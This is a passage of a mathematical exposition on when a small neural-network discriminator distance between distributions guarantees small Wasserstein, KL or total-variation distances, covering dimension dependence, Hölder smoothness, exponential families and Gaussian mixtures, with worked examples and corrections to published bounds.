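For the rippled densities, W1 equals (2/π)√δ, or about 0.64√δ. The square root in the one-dimensional bound therefore cannot be improved, and only the best constant, between 0.64 and 4, remains unknown. With k = 2, these densities have W1 just over 0.1 at a neural-network distance of 0.025, so a distance of 0.025 is too large to guarantee that W1 is at most 0.1.

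### The cost of dimension

In higher dimensions the weights grow faster. A ReLU unit bends along a single hyperplane and is constant in every direction parallel to it. Building a function that varies in many directions, such as a small bump, requires combining units with many orientations, and their large positive and negative weights must cancel everywhere except at the bump.

Zhang and colleagues take the rate from an approximation theorem of Bach (2017). On the unit ball in d dimensions, the error for Lipschitz functions falls like r^(−2/(d+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Substituting κ = 2/(d+1) into κ/(κ+1) gives

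W1 ≤ C · δ^(2/(d+3))

again up to a logarithmic factor, with a constant C that depends on d. They state the result for the bounded-Lipschitz distance, the IPM over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. On the unit ball this is the same as W1. A 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most 2 across the ball, so adding a constant brings it into the allowed range, and the constant does not affect the gap. If the units are powers, max(0, t)^α, the exponent becomes 1/(α + (d+1)/2), so smoother units give a weaker guarantee.

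The exponent is 1/2 in one dimension, which agrees with the direct calculation, 1/5 in seven dimensions and 1/50 in 97. With C and the logarithmic factor set to 1, bounding W1 by 0.1 requires a neural-network distance of at most 10^(−2) in one dimension, 10^(−5) in seven and 10^(−50) in 97. The true constants may require an even smaller distance, as the one-dimensional threshold of 0.000625 suggests.

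Measuring such small distances takes many samples, because the sampling error falls only like 1/√m. A distance of 10^(−5) requires about 10^10 samples, and 10^(−50) about 10^100. Zhang and colleagues combine the two rates and find that, if training works perfectly, the bound on W1 falls like m^(−1/(d+3)). A direct estimate of W1 has an error of order m^(−1/d). Certifying a small W1 for arbitrary distributions therefore takes no fewer samples with the neural-network distance than with W1 itself.

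A memorized sample shows that no proof can remove the dependence on dimension. Let P be uniform on the unit ball in 97 dimensions, and let Q be uniform on a million independent points from P. To turn P into Q, each bit of P's probability has to move to one of those points. Balls of radius t around the points cover at most a fraction 10^6 · t^97 of the volume, so the average distance to the nearest point, and therefore W1, is at least 0.85. But a bound in the proofs of Park and colleagues shows that, for single ReLU units, the neural-network distance between P and an m-point sample averages at most about 7.2/√m, which here is 0.0072.

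With 10^96 points, W1 is slightly above 0.1, while the neural-network distance averages at most about 7 × 10^(−48). Any threshold that guarantees W1 ≤ 0.1 for all pairs of distributions must therefore be below about 7 × 10^(−48), so the figure of 10^(−50) is close to the best possible. The same reasoning applies to any class of larger networks whose sampling error falls like 1/√m. For such a class, no general bound can have an exponent above 2/d when d > 2.

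### Smoother test functions

W1 covers every 1-Lipschitz function, including ones with fine ripples and sharp creases. The guarantee improves if only smoother functions matter. Hölder smoothness measures how smooth a function is with a number β, which need not be whole. For β between 0 and 1, a function f has smoothness β if it is bounded and |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|^β, which is the Lipschitz condition when β = 1. For larger β, the derivatives must also satisfy bounds. A function of smoothness 2.5, for example, has bounded first and second derivatives, and its second derivatives change by at most a constant times |x − y|^0.5. The Hölder norm adds up these bounds, and the Hölder IPM is the largest gap in expectation over all functions with norm at most 1.

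Park and colleagues compare this IPM with the distance for single ReLU units max(0, θ · x + μ), where θ has length 1 and μ lies between −1 and 1. For any two distributions on the unit ball, they prove that

Hölder IPM ≤ c · δ^(2β/(d+3)) if β < (d+3)/2

Hölder IPM ≤ c · δ if β > (d+3)/2

The constant c depends on d and β, and Park and colleagues do not give its value. Their proof has the same structure as Zhang and colleagues' proof of their bound, but uses newer approximation results from Yang and Zhou (2024). Above the threshold, networks with a fixed total weight M can approximate any function of norm 1 arbitrarily closely as units are added, so the approximation error vanishes and only Mδ remains. Below the threshold, the total weight has to grow as the error shrinks, with κ = 2β/(d + 3 − 2β), so κ/(κ+1) = 2β/(d+3). The theorem omits the case β = (d+3)/2, where the approximation results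 can carry an extra logarithmic factor. Park and colleagues state the theorem for every dimension, although the approximation lemma in their proof assumes at least three.

With c set to 1, a guarantee of 0.1 requires the following neural-network distances:

| Dimension | β = 1 (Lipschitz) | β = 4 | β = 10 | Bound is linear for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^(−2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | β above 2 |
| 7 | 10^(−5) | 0.056 | 0.1 | β above 5 |
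| 97 | 10^(−50) | 3 × 10^(−13) | 10^(−5) | β above 50 |

The linear bound never applies to W1, because W1 corresponds to β = 1 and the threshold for β is at least 2 in every dimension. In 97 dimensions, the linear bound covers only functions whose derivatives are controlled up to about order 50.

The theorem is most useful when the relevant function is known. Park and colleagues apply it to causal inference, where untreated patients are reweighted so that their characteristics resemble those of treated patients. Part of the remaining error is a difference in the averages of one function, the expected outcome without treatment given a patient's characteristics. With n patients, this part shrinks like 1/√n if the function is smooth enough for the linear bound, and like n^(−β/(d+3)) otherwise. They also apply the theorem to fairness by learning a representation of people's data whose distribution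 is nearly the same for two groups. Any sufficiently smooth predictor that uses the representation then has similar average outputs for both groups.

For a generative model, the question is often how frequently an output falls into some category E, and the indicator of a category is a step, with no smoothness at all. The earlier W1 bound on Q(E) replaced the step with a ramp that reaches 0 at distance r from E. A smooth ramp does the same here, but its Hölder norm grows like r^(−β), so the linear bound becomes

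Q(E) ≤ P(E_r) + C · r^(−β) · δ

where E_r is again the set of points within r of E. In 97 dimensions β has to exceed 50, so for r = 0.1 the factor multiplying δ is above 10^50. The cost that smoothness removed from the exponent has returned in the norm. (Smoothness of the densities of P and Q, as opposed to smoothness of the test function, is a separate condition and matters for total variation.)

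### A unit with an adjustable slope

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual differences between data sets may be much easier to detect. Park and Kim (2026) provide some evidence in *A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric*. Their test, which decides from two samples whether they came from the same distribution, measures the distance between the samples with a slightly more flexible unit, the parametric ReLU. This unit outputs t for positive t and ℓt for negative t, where t = θ · x + μ. With μ = 0, a slope of ℓ = 1 would make the unit linear, so that it compares means, while ℓ = −1 gives |t|, which compares spreads. Park and Kim let ℓ range from −1 to 0.5 because slopes near 1 make the unit almost linear and weaken the test.

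The extra parameter ℓ cannot change the exponents. A parametric ReLU is a weighted sum of two ordinary units, max(0, t) − ℓ max(0, −t), with total weight 1 + |ℓ| ≤ 2, so the new distance lies between the old one and twice the old one. It is also easy to compute, because the gap is linear in ℓ and checking the two end values is enough.

In the simulations, Park and Kim drew between 200 and 1,000 points in total, in 2 to 16 dimensions, and calibrated each test to a 5% false-alarm rate. When one coordinate's mean moved by 0.3, their test detected the difference most often, and its lead grew with the dimension. When one coordinate's variance rose from 1 to 1.8, their test again detected the difference most often or nearly so, while the plain ReLU test was clearly weaker. When the distributions differed only in the correlation between two coordinates, +0.2 in one and −0.2 in the other, their test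 did about as well as one based on the Wasserstein distance in two dimensions and better in higher dimensions.

The neural-network test did relatively poorly on heavy-tailed data from Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. The theory assumes a bounded domain, and ReLU outputs are unbounded, so a few extreme points can dominate the averages. With 512 dimensions and small samples, the Wasserstein test outperformed it on changes of scale.

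Park and Kim also tried to distinguish four real tabular datasets from synthetic versions made by a GAN for tabular data. They did the same with school portraits of 1955–1974 and 1975–1994, using 512 numerical features from a pretrained image network. The table shows the power of six of the tests. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is an IPM over smooth functions defined by a kernel.

| Data (total sample) | Parametric ReLU | ReLU | Sigmoid unit | Two-layer network | Wasserstein | MMD |
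|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (200) | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.899 | 0.663 |
| Covertype (80) | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.640 | 0.582 | 0.908 | 0.835 |
| Loan (60) | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.907 | 0.932 |
| Thyroid (200) | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.443 | 0.613 | 0.636 | 0.801 |
| Portraits (80) | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.875 | 0.924 |

On these data, the adjustable slope had almost no effect. The two-layer network did worse than a single ReLU unit on every data set, perhaps because it is harder to train. With only 40 portraits, it did not detect a difference in any trial.

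With eighty portraits, a single unit detected a difference in 512 dimensions more than nine times out of ten. The worst-case theory is not useful at that sample size. Park and Kim prove that their test detects any difference above a certain threshold in the Hölder IPM, but for Lipschitz functions in 512 dimensions that threshold shrinks only as n^(−1/515), up to a logarithmic factor. The portraits evidently differ along a single direction in the feature space, which is the kind of difference a ReLU unit detects best.

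This is encouraging for comparing two fixed data sets, but less so for training. Nobody had adjusted the later portraits or the synthetic tables to reduce the distance measured by a single ReLU unit. Training a generator against such a unit removes the differences that the unit can detect, so a small distance at the end is weak evidence that the other differences are small.

### Data of low intrinsic dimension

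The dimension in all these bounds is the number of coordinates. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, even if such images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models*, study how such structure affects GANs. They measure dimension by counting the balls of radius ε needed to cover all but a small fraction of the probability. If the count grows like ε^(−s) as ε shrinks, the data have intrinsic dimension s, whatever the number of coordinates. Because the count leaves out a small fraction of the probability, a few unusual points scattered across the whole space need not raise the dimension.

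Chakraborty and Bartlett prove that, with n samples and suitably chosen networks, the expected W1 between the target and the trained generator is at most of order n^(−1/s). If s = 7 and the constants are 1, the bound is 0.1 at 10^7 samples, even if the data have thousands of coordinates. Their analysis uses a discriminator that ranges over all functions of a given Hölder smoothness and treats neural networks as a practical approximation to that class, so the theorem does not show that a small neural-network distance implies a small W1.

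They also prove an approximation result, but it does not fill the gap. It shows that a ReLU network needs roughly ε^(−s/α) weights to approximate a function of smoothness α with error ε, where earlier results required ε^(−d/α). The bound on W1 depends on the total size of the weights, and this result gives only their number. The result also controls only the average error under the data distribution P, while the three-part inequality includes the error under Q as well. If the generator's outputs lie away from the data, an approximation may have a large error under Q even if its error under P is small.

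The bound certainly improves when P and Q both lie on the same flat s-dimensional subspace, within the unit ball. On that subspace, the ReLU units include all those of s-dimensional space, so the exponent is 2/(s+3). With s = 7 and 3,072 coordinates, guaranteeing a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.1 requires a neural-network distance of 10^(−5), while the general bound requires less than 10^(−1,500). This argument fails if the data lie on a curved surface or the generator's outputs stray from the surface containing the data. In those cases, the memorized sample shows only that the exponent cannot exceed 2/s, which does not rule out a much better bound than the general one but does not prove one either.

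## When does a small distance bound the KL divergence?

A guarantee for W1 requires sums of discriminators that approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. KL is a stronger measure than W1 in most settings, but a guarantee for it depends on only one function, the log-density ratio log(p(x)/q(x)). By definition, KL(P||Q) is the average of this function under P. KL(Q||P) is the average of log(q/p) under Q, and log(q/p) is −log(p/q). When both divergences are finite, adding them gives

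KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P) = E_P[log(p/q)] − E_Q[log(p/q)]

The right-hand side is a gap between two averages of a single function, which is the kind of quantity a discriminator measures. Write J for the sum on the left, which statisticians call the Jeffreys divergence, and δ for the neural-network distance. Suppose the log ratio equals a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant, and let V be its variation norm, the least total weight of any such sum. The gap is at most this norm times δ, as for any other function, so

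J ≤ V · δ

Zhang and colleagues prove this for distributions with positive densities. Neither KL divergence can be negative, so the bound on J also bounds each of them. The bound on J is linear in δ, whereas the general bound on W1 has an exponent that shrinks as the dimension grows. The bound on J depends on the dimension only through V, if at all.

### Two pairs of normal distributions

Let P be the normal distribution N(0, 1) and let Q be N(m, 1), the same distribution shifted by m. The squares in the two log densities cancel, leaving

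log(p/q) = −mx + m²/2

If the discriminators are linear, f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ 1, the largest gap is |m|, the difference between the means, so δ = |m|. The log ratio is |m| times a discriminator plus a constant, so V = |m| too. The bound is then |m| · |m| = m². Each KL divergence is m²/2, so their sum is also m² and the bound is exact.

Now let Q be N(0, 4), which has the same mean as P but twice the standard deviation. The log ratio is

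log(p/q) = log 2 − 3x²/8

Its average is 0.318 under P and −0.807 under Q, so J is 1.125 nats. The means agree, so the linear discriminators have no gap and δ is 0. This does not contradict the inequality, because no sum of linear functions equals a quadratic. Adding the discriminators wx² with |w| ≤ 1 raises the distance to 3, the difference between the variances. V becomes 3/8, and the bound of 9/8 is again exact.

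### Approximating the log ratio

Usually the discriminators can only approximate the log ratio. Write g for the log ratio, and suppose that a function f with variation norm r is within ε of g everywhere. As in the three-part bound for W1, f contributes at most rδ to the gap of g, and the approximation error contributes at most ε under each distribution. Hence

J ≤ rδ + 2ε

Bai and colleagues state a version in which f is itself a discriminator, so that r = 1, but they write ε where it should be 2ε. The bound with ε fails for a pair of biased coins. Let P give heads with probability 0.9 and Q with probability 0.1. The log ratio is 2.197 for heads and −2.197 for tails, and J is 3.516. Suppose the only discriminators are the constant 0 and a function equal to 2.097 for heads and −2.097 for tails, so that ε = 0.1. Then δ is 3.356, and J exceeds it by 0.16, which is more than ε but less than 2ε.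 The error doesn't matter when the discriminators include the exact log ratio, since ε is then 0.

The smaller error term is in fact correct when P and Q are close. On the probability that they share, the error contributes equally to both averages and cancels, so its gap is at most 2ε times the total variation. Pinsker's inequality, applied in both directions, bounds total variation by ½√J. The error term is therefore at most ε√J, which is no more than ε if J is at most 1. Solving J ≤ rδ + ε√J for J gives

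J ≤ 2rδ + ε²

The bound shrinks faster as δ falls if the approximation error is squared. If ε falls like r^(−κ) as the total weight r grows, Zhang and colleagues obtain a bound of order δ^(κ/(κ+1)), while the squared version gives δ^(2κ/(2κ+1)). For example, if the log ratio is 1-Lipschitz on the interval from −1 to 1 and the discriminators are single ReLU units, the piecewise linear construction used earlier for W1 gives κ = 1. At δ = 0.000001, the bound on J is then 0.004 with the error term 2ε and about 0.0005 with the squared error.

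A dense span alone guarantees nothing about KL. Let P be uniform on this interval, and let Q have the density ½(1 + ½cos(kπx)), a rippled version of P that stays between ¼ and ¾. The log ratio is smooth and bounded for every k, and ReLU units can approximate it as closely as one likes. For single ReLU units the distance is

δ = 1/(2k²π²)

which falls to about 0.000005 at k = 100. W1 falls too, to about 0.001. But J is 1 − √(3/4), or 0.134 nats, whatever the value of k. Finer ripples move probability a shorter way without changing how far the density ratio departs from 1. The total weight needed to build the log ratio grows like k², and this exactly offsets the decline in δ.

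If the ripples also become shallower, so that the slope of the log ratio stays near 1, J is about ½δ^(2/3). The squared bound for κ = 1 has the same exponent, so no general bound for Lipschitz log ratios on the interval can have a better exponent.

With Bach's approximation rate in d dimensions, κ = 2/(d+1), the squared bound becomes δ^(4/(d+5)), up to a logarithmic factor. If the constants are set to 1, guaranteeing J ≤ 0.1 in 97 dimensions would require a distance of about 3 × 10^(−26). This modest smoothness is therefore not enough for a useful guarantee in high dimensions, which needs discriminators whose form suits the log ratio.

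### The compatibility coefficient

The log ratio changes whenever training changes Q, so a guarantee for the trained generator has to cover every Q that training might produce. Zhang and colleagues define a compatibility coefficient Λ for this purpose, as the largest variation norm of log(q/p) over all generators in the family. (Reversing the ratio only changes the sign of the function, which leaves the norm unchanged if the class contains −f whenever it contains f.)

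They combine Λ with the sampling error. Let Q̂ be the trained generator, m the number of samples from P, R_m the Rademacher complexity defined earlier, and Δ the largest absolute value that any discriminator outputs. With probability at least 1 − η,

KL(P||Q̂) ≤ Λ · ( 4R_m + 2Δ√(2 log(1/η)/m) + Δ√(2K) + τ )

Here K is the smallest KL(P||Q) over the generators in the family, so the third term is the error that arises when the family does not contain P. The last term, τ, is the amount by which the trained generator's distance to the sample exceeds the smallest possible distance. The printed corollary has √K, but its proof uses Pinsker's inequality and gives √(2K).

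A larger generator family can reduce K but can also raise Λ. A richer discriminator class can lower Λ, but it raises R_m. Unlike the earlier bound in neural-network distance, the KL bound depends on the size of the generator family.

The bound can be very loose even in an easy case. Suppose the model densities on the interval from −1 to 1 are proportional to e^(θx), with θ between −2 and 2, P is one of them, and the discriminators are wx with |w| ≤ 1. The log ratio of two members is linear with slope at most 4, so Λ is at most 4. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the terms in brackets total at most 0.089 if training is perfect, so the bound on KL is 0.36 nats. The actual KL divergence is typically about 0.00005 nats. Most of the gap arises because Λ is the largest norm in the whole family, while the norm for the trained generator shrinks as Q̂ approaches P.

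Λ can also be infinite, for several reasons:

- **Missing outputs.** If Q never produces an event that has probability one in a million under P, the log ratio is infinite on that event. Yet a generator that matches P otherwise has a gap of at most 0.000001 for any discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution on a memorized sample is an extreme case when P is continuous.
- **The wrong functions.** Linear discriminators cannot produce the log ratio of two normal distributions with different variances, however large the weights.
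- **Unbounded log ratios.** The corollary assumes bounded discriminators, and every finite weighted sum of bounded functions is bounded. It therefore excludes even N(0, 1) and N(m, 1) on the whole line. The inequality J ≤ Vδ does cover them.
- **No common limit.** Every generator may have a finite norm while the family has none. If Q is N(0, s²) and s can be arbitrarily small, the coefficient of x² in the log ratio grows without limit.

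Image generators tend to have the first problem, or something close to it, because both distributions concentrate on thin regions of the space. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why the likelihood of test data can fall while the GAN loss improves.

They illustrate this with eight narrow Gaussians arranged on a circle in the plane. Their generator was also a mixture of eight Gaussians, so it could match the target exactly. After training against a network with four hidden layers, its samples were nearly indistinguishable from the real ones, but the test log-likelihood was −∞ more than half of the time in the later stage of training. A Gaussian mixture has positive density everywhere, so the infinite values were presumably numerical underflow, but they indicate that some test points had extremely low density under Q. On a single two-dimensional Gaussian, where quadratic discriminators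 can represent every log ratio, training with those discriminators raised the test likelihood steadily, and it ended higher than with a network of 500 ReLU units.

Λ is also hard to use in practice because its definition involves the unknown target. If the target is realizable, however, the largest norm over all pairs of generators is an upper bound on Λ, and one can work it out from the family alone. Bai and colleagues take this approach, choosing discriminators to suit a known family of generators.

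### Gaussians with single ReLU units

The simplest of their families contains the Gaussians in d dimensions whose means have length at most M and whose standard deviation in every direction lies between σ_min and σ_max. The discriminators are single ReLU units max(0, v · x + b), with |v| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ M. For any two members of the family, the constants in the proof give

W1 ≤ 2√(2π) · √d · (σ_max/σ_min) · δ

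The proof first bounds the distance between the means. A linear function is the difference of two ReLU units, t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t), so the expectation of at least one unit must differ between the two distributions by at least half the distance between the means. To detect a difference in spread along a direction v, the proof uses a ReLU unit with its bend midway between the two projected means. The unit's expectations then differ by at least 1/√(2π) times the difference between the standard deviations in that direction. This bounds the difference in the direction where the covariances differ most. They may differ equally in other directions, and allowing for all d of them introduces the factor √d.

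In 97 dimensions, with standard deviations between 1 and 2, a distance of 0.001 guarantees that W1 is at most 0.1. Under the general bound, the same guarantee requires a distance of about 10^(−50). The sampling error is of order (M + σ_max√d)/√n, so if the means are not far from the origin, a few hundred million samples reduce it to about 0.001, ignoring constants.

A discriminator that depends on only one direction cannot avoid the factor √d. Let P be the standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and let Q be the same distribution stretched by 10% in every direction. Projected onto any line, the two differ by only 0.080 in W1, so no 1-Lipschitz function of v · x can have a larger gap. A ReLU unit has a gap of 0.040. The full W1 is about 1.0, because a typical point lies about 10 units from the origin and must move a tenth of that distance. The function |x|, the distance from the origin,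 depends on every direction and has the full gap of about 1.0.

KL accumulates over the directions as well, and J is 1.8 nats in this example. Bai and colleagues nevertheless prove that J is at most a constant times

√d · σ_max · (√d · σ_max + M) · δ / σ_min³

The log ratio of two Gaussians is generally quadratic, and no finite total weight of ReLU units reproduces a quadratic on the whole space, so J ≤ Vδ does not apply. The argument for Gaussians instead uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on the average squared distance that mass moves when one distribution is transported to the other. This distance bounds the gap of the log density because the slope of a Gaussian's log density grows only linearly with distance from the mean. Within the Gaussian family, the ReLU distance in turn bounds the Wasserstein-2 distance.

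### Exponential families

An exponential family consists of densities of the form

p_θ(x) = exp(θ · T(x)) / Z(θ)

where T(x) is a fixed list of features called sufficient statistics, and Z(θ) makes the total probability 1. The Gaussians on the line are an example, with T(x) = (x, x²). Bai and colleagues take the discriminators v · T(x) with |v| ≤ 1, which suit the family exactly. The log ratio of two members is (θ₁ − θ₂) · T(x) plus a constant, so its variation norm is |θ₁ − θ₂|, and the neural-network distance is the length of the difference between the two average feature lists.

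Their theorem assumes that the curvature of log Z lies between two positive numbers, γ and β. This curvature is the covariance matrix of T(X), so the lower limit means that no normalized combination of the features is nearly constant under any member of the family. The average of T is the gradient of log Z, and so

γ|θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ δ ≤ β|θ₁ − θ₂|

Integrating the curvature also shows that KL lies between ½γ|θ₁ − θ₂|² and ½β|θ₁ − θ₂|². Combining the two statements gives

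γ√(2·KL/β) ≤ δ ≤ β√(2·KL/γ)

The published theorem omits both factors of √2. Its lower bound is still true, only weaker, but its upper bound needs the factor.

In such a family KL shrinks like δ², as in the example of the shifted normal distribution. The log-ratio inequality gives an even simpler form. Since V = |θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ δ/γ,

J ≤ δ²/γ

For the densities proportional to e^(θx), γ is 0.174, so J is at most 0.046 at the same distance of 0.089. The compatibility coefficient gave a bound of 0.36.

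Rare events make γ small. Suppose T(x) is 1 on an event E and 0 elsewhere, and the family allows probabilities for E from one in a million to one half. The variance of T can then be as low as one millionth. If P(E) is one in a million and Q(E) is 1%, then δ is 0.01 and the bound δ²/γ is 100 nats. With the actual norm of 9.2, the product Vδ is 0.092, which is the exact value of J.

Bai and colleagues also bound W1 when the space has finite diameter D, but the printed inequality has D on the wrong side. It gives a lower bound on δ of order (Dγ/√β) · W1. From W1 ≤ D · TV and Pinsker's inequality, W1 ≤ D√(KL/2), and the KL bound above turns this into

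δ ≥ (2γ / (D√β)) · W1

so D belongs in the denominator. A space of two points at distance D confirms it. If T is 1 at one point and 0 at the other, W1 is D times the difference in probabilities, and δ is that difference, so δ = W1/D. Moving the points apart raises W1 but leaves δ, γ and β as they were. Their proof in fact starts from the correct inequality between W1 and KL and goes wrong in its last step.

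### Mixtures of Gaussians

A distribution with several separate peaks tests whether a generator can drop some of them. For mixtures of k Gaussians with identity covariance, the log density is

−|x|²/2 + log Σ wⱼ exp(μⱼ · x − |μⱼ|²/2)

plus a constant, where wⱼ and μⱼ are the weight and mean of component j. The quadratic term is the same for every member of the family and cancels in the log ratio. What remains is a difference of two functions of the form "log of a sum of exponentials", each of which a network with one hidden layer can compute. Bai and colleagues use all such differences as discriminators. The log ratio is then itself a discriminator, so V is at most 1 and J ≤ δ.

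If the means have length at most M, every 1-Lipschitz function is sub-Gaussian under these mixtures with parameter M² + 1. The transport inequality then gives

W1 ≤ √((M² + 1) · δ)

With M = 10, a distance of 0.0001 guarantees that W1 is at most about 0.1 in any dimension. The sampling error is of order √(kd log n/n), up to factors that depend on M, k and the smallest allowed weight, so the number of samples needed does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

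These discriminators always detect a dropped peak. Suppose the target has two well-separated components of equal weight, and the generator gives one of them a weight of only 0.001. Then J is about 3.4 nats, and the distance is at least as large. The family contains no generators that output only the points in a finite sample, which would be harder to detect.

The theorem assumes that the target belongs to the family and that the covariances are known and fixed. In the toy experiment with eight Gaussians, the generator could also change the widths of its components. Without a lower limit on the widths, the log ratios have no common bound, and the theorem does not apply.

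### Why a lower bound on KL is easier

If discriminators can estimate the difference of averages, one might hope to estimate KL directly and avoid these conditions. The usual starting point is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) credits to Donsker and Varadhan (1975). It also underlies the transport inequality between W1 and KL. For every function φ for which the averages are finite,

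KL(P||Q) ≥ E_P[φ] − log E_Q[e^φ]

and the largest value of the right-hand side over all φ equals KL. A short proof appears in *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* (2026). With g again the log ratio, E_P[φ] − KL(P||Q) is the average of φ − g under P. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of this average is at most E_P[e^(φ−g)]. Since e^(−g) is q/p, that is an average under Q, namely E_Q[e^φ], when the densities are positive. Taking logarithms gives the formula. Equality holds when φ is the log ratio plus any constant.

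The same paper shows that, for each φ, this lower bound is at least as high as the one from the f-GAN objective, E_P[φ] − E_Q[e^(φ−1)], because log t is never more than t/e.

Any network can serve as φ, and Belghazi and colleagues used this in 2018 to estimate mutual information, the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the one in which its parts are independent. Restricting φ to a set of networks can lower the maximum but cannot raise it, so the result is a lower bound on KL. If the best network gives 0.5, KL is at least 0.5 nats, and the two distributions still differ after training. A maximum of 0 doesn't limit how large KL could be.

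Linear functions recover the forward KL for one of the two pairs of normal distributions but not for the other. For N(0, 1) against N(m, 1), φ(x) = −mx gives m²/2, which is the exact forward KL. For N(0, 1) against N(0, 4), φ(x) = wx gives −2w², which is at most 0, although the forward KL is 0.318 nats.

An upper bound on KL needs an assumption about the log ratio here too. If some network φ in the class is within ε of the log ratio everywhere, then E_P[φ] falls short of KL by at most ε, and log E_Q[e^φ] is at most ε. The maximum of E_P[φ] − log E_Q[e^φ] over the class is therefore within 2ε of KL. As with the original GAN loss, an unrestricted φ can completely separate finite samples from P and Q if both distributions are continuous, which makes the estimate infinite even when P equals Q.

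In *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, Foss and Lamperski (2025) fix the hidden weights of a one-layer ReLU network at random and train only the output weights, which makes the optimization problem convex. With N units and T samples from each distribution, they bound the error of the KL estimate by a constant times N^(−1/2) + T^(−1/3), with high probability over the random weights.

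The theorem requires both distributions to lie in a ball, and their log ratio to extend to a function on the whole space that meets a smoothness condition. In d dimensions, that condition controls derivatives up to order d + 1. Part of the constant grows exponentially with the smoothness bound, and Foss and Lamperski note that this bound is typically unknown in practice.

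## When does a small distance bound total variation?

When sums of discriminators can reproduce the log-density ratio, the bounds on J, the sum of the forward and reverse KL, also bound total variation through Pinsker's inequality. When they cannot, a guarantee has to account for the indicator of the region where p exceeds q, because its expectations under p and q differ by exactly the total variation. The indicator jumps between 0 and 1 at the region's borders, but a network with a limited slope has to replace these jumps with ramps. If the region consists of thin pieces, the ramps may not have enough space to reach full height.

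For example, let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q have the density 1 + sin(2πkx) for a whole number k. The density of Q is above that of P on k intervals, each of length 1/(2k). Total variation is half the average of |sin(2πkx)|, which is 1/π, or about 0.32. The reverse KL is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats, and the forward KL is ln 2, or about 0.69. None of these depends on k. The cumulative distribution functions, however, differ by (1 − cos(2πkx))/(2πk), which gives

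W1 = 1/(2πk)

This is 0.16 at k = 1 and 0.0016 at k = 100.

The means of P and Q also differ by exactly 1/(2πk), so the function f(x) = x attains W1. A single ReLU unit computes this function on the interval, so the neural-network distance for such units equals W1. In this example, the neural-network distance therefore differs from total variation only because W1 does. A discriminator with slope at most L has a gap of at most L/(2πk), so a gap of 0.1 at k = 100 requires a slope of at least 63. The function ½(1 + sin(2πkx)) has a gap of 0.25, but its slope reaches 314 at the same k.

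### Smooth densities

Fine ripples of a fixed height have large derivatives. In the example, the slope of Q's density averages 4k in absolute value, so a limit on this average limits k. Shallower ripples can be finer under the same limit. If the density is 1 + a·sin(2πkx), total variation is a/π and W1 is a/(2πk). A limit on the average size of the t-th derivative forces a to shrink like k^(−t) as k grows. Total variation then shrinks at the same rate and W1 shrinks like k^(−(t+1)), so total variation is proportional to W1^(t/(t+1)).

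A general inequality has the same exponent. Suppose P and Q have densities on d-dimensional space whose t-th derivatives are integrable, and let B be the total integral of the absolute values of those derivatives. Then

TV(P, Q) ≤ C · B^(1/(t+1)) · W1^(t/(t+1))

where C depends on t and d. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, prove a bound of this kind on the way to a result about stochastic processes. They credit Chae and Walker (2020) with the original sharp inequality between total variation and W1.

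The proof smooths both densities with a kernel, which replaces each value by a weighted average over a neighborhood of width h. Write p_h and q_h for the results, and split the difference into three parts:

p − q = (p − p_h) + (p_h − q_h) + (q_h − q)

If the kernel cancels the lower-order terms in Taylor's formula, smoothing changes a density with t derivatives by an amount of order h^t. For t above 2, such a kernel must take some negative values. The paper's definition excludes these kernels, but the proof works without this restriction. To bound the middle part, the distance between the smoothed distributions, take any function φ with values between −1 and 1. The difference between its means under the two smoothed distributions equals the difference between the means of a smoothed version of φ under P and Q. The smoothed φ has slope at most of order 1/h, so this difference is at most of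 order W1/h. The total is at most of order Bh^t + W1/h, and choosing h to balance the two terms gives the inequality.

On the line with t = 1, a plain average over a window of width h gives explicit constants:

TV ≤ hB/8 + W1/h

With the best choice of h, the right-hand side becomes √(B · W1/2). For a density with one peak, the integral of |p′| is twice the height of the peak. For the standard normal distribution and the same distribution shifted by 0.1, B is therefore about 1.6, and the bound is 0.28, while the actual total variation is 0.040. The bound is loose because it also covers pairs of densities whose difference has fine ripples, and the difference between these two is a single broad wave.

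As t grows, the exponent t/(t+1) approaches 1. Ivkovic and Rásonyi (2025), in *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances*, consider densities that have derivatives of every order, all of which decay faster than any power of |x|. They bound a version of total variation that gives extra weight to points far from the origin by C · W_q^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. Here W_q is the Wasserstein distance based on the q-th power of the distance moved, with q above 1. Under stronger conditions, they replace the ε with a factor of |ln W_q|^(2d+1), where d is the dimension. The resulting bound is close to linear in W_q only when d is small. In 97 dimensions, the factor is about 10^129 at W_q = 0.01.

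Smoothness alone doesn't bound KL. Two smooth bumps with slightly different supports have a small total variation and an infinite KL divergence. On a bounded domain, a floor under the densities solves this. If both densities lie between m and M, then

KL(P||Q) ≤ ∫ (p − q)²/q ≤ (2M/m) · TV(P, Q)

The first inequality holds for all densities, and the second uses |p − q| ≤ M and q ≥ m.

### From the neural-network distance to total variation

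For ReLU units on the unit ball, W1 is at most of order δ^(2/(d+3)), where δ is the neural-network distance. Total variation is in turn at most of order W1^(t/(t+1)). Together, these bounds imply that total variation is at most of order δ^(2t/((t+1)(d+3))). In seven dimensions with one derivative (d = 7, t = 1), the exponent is 1/10.

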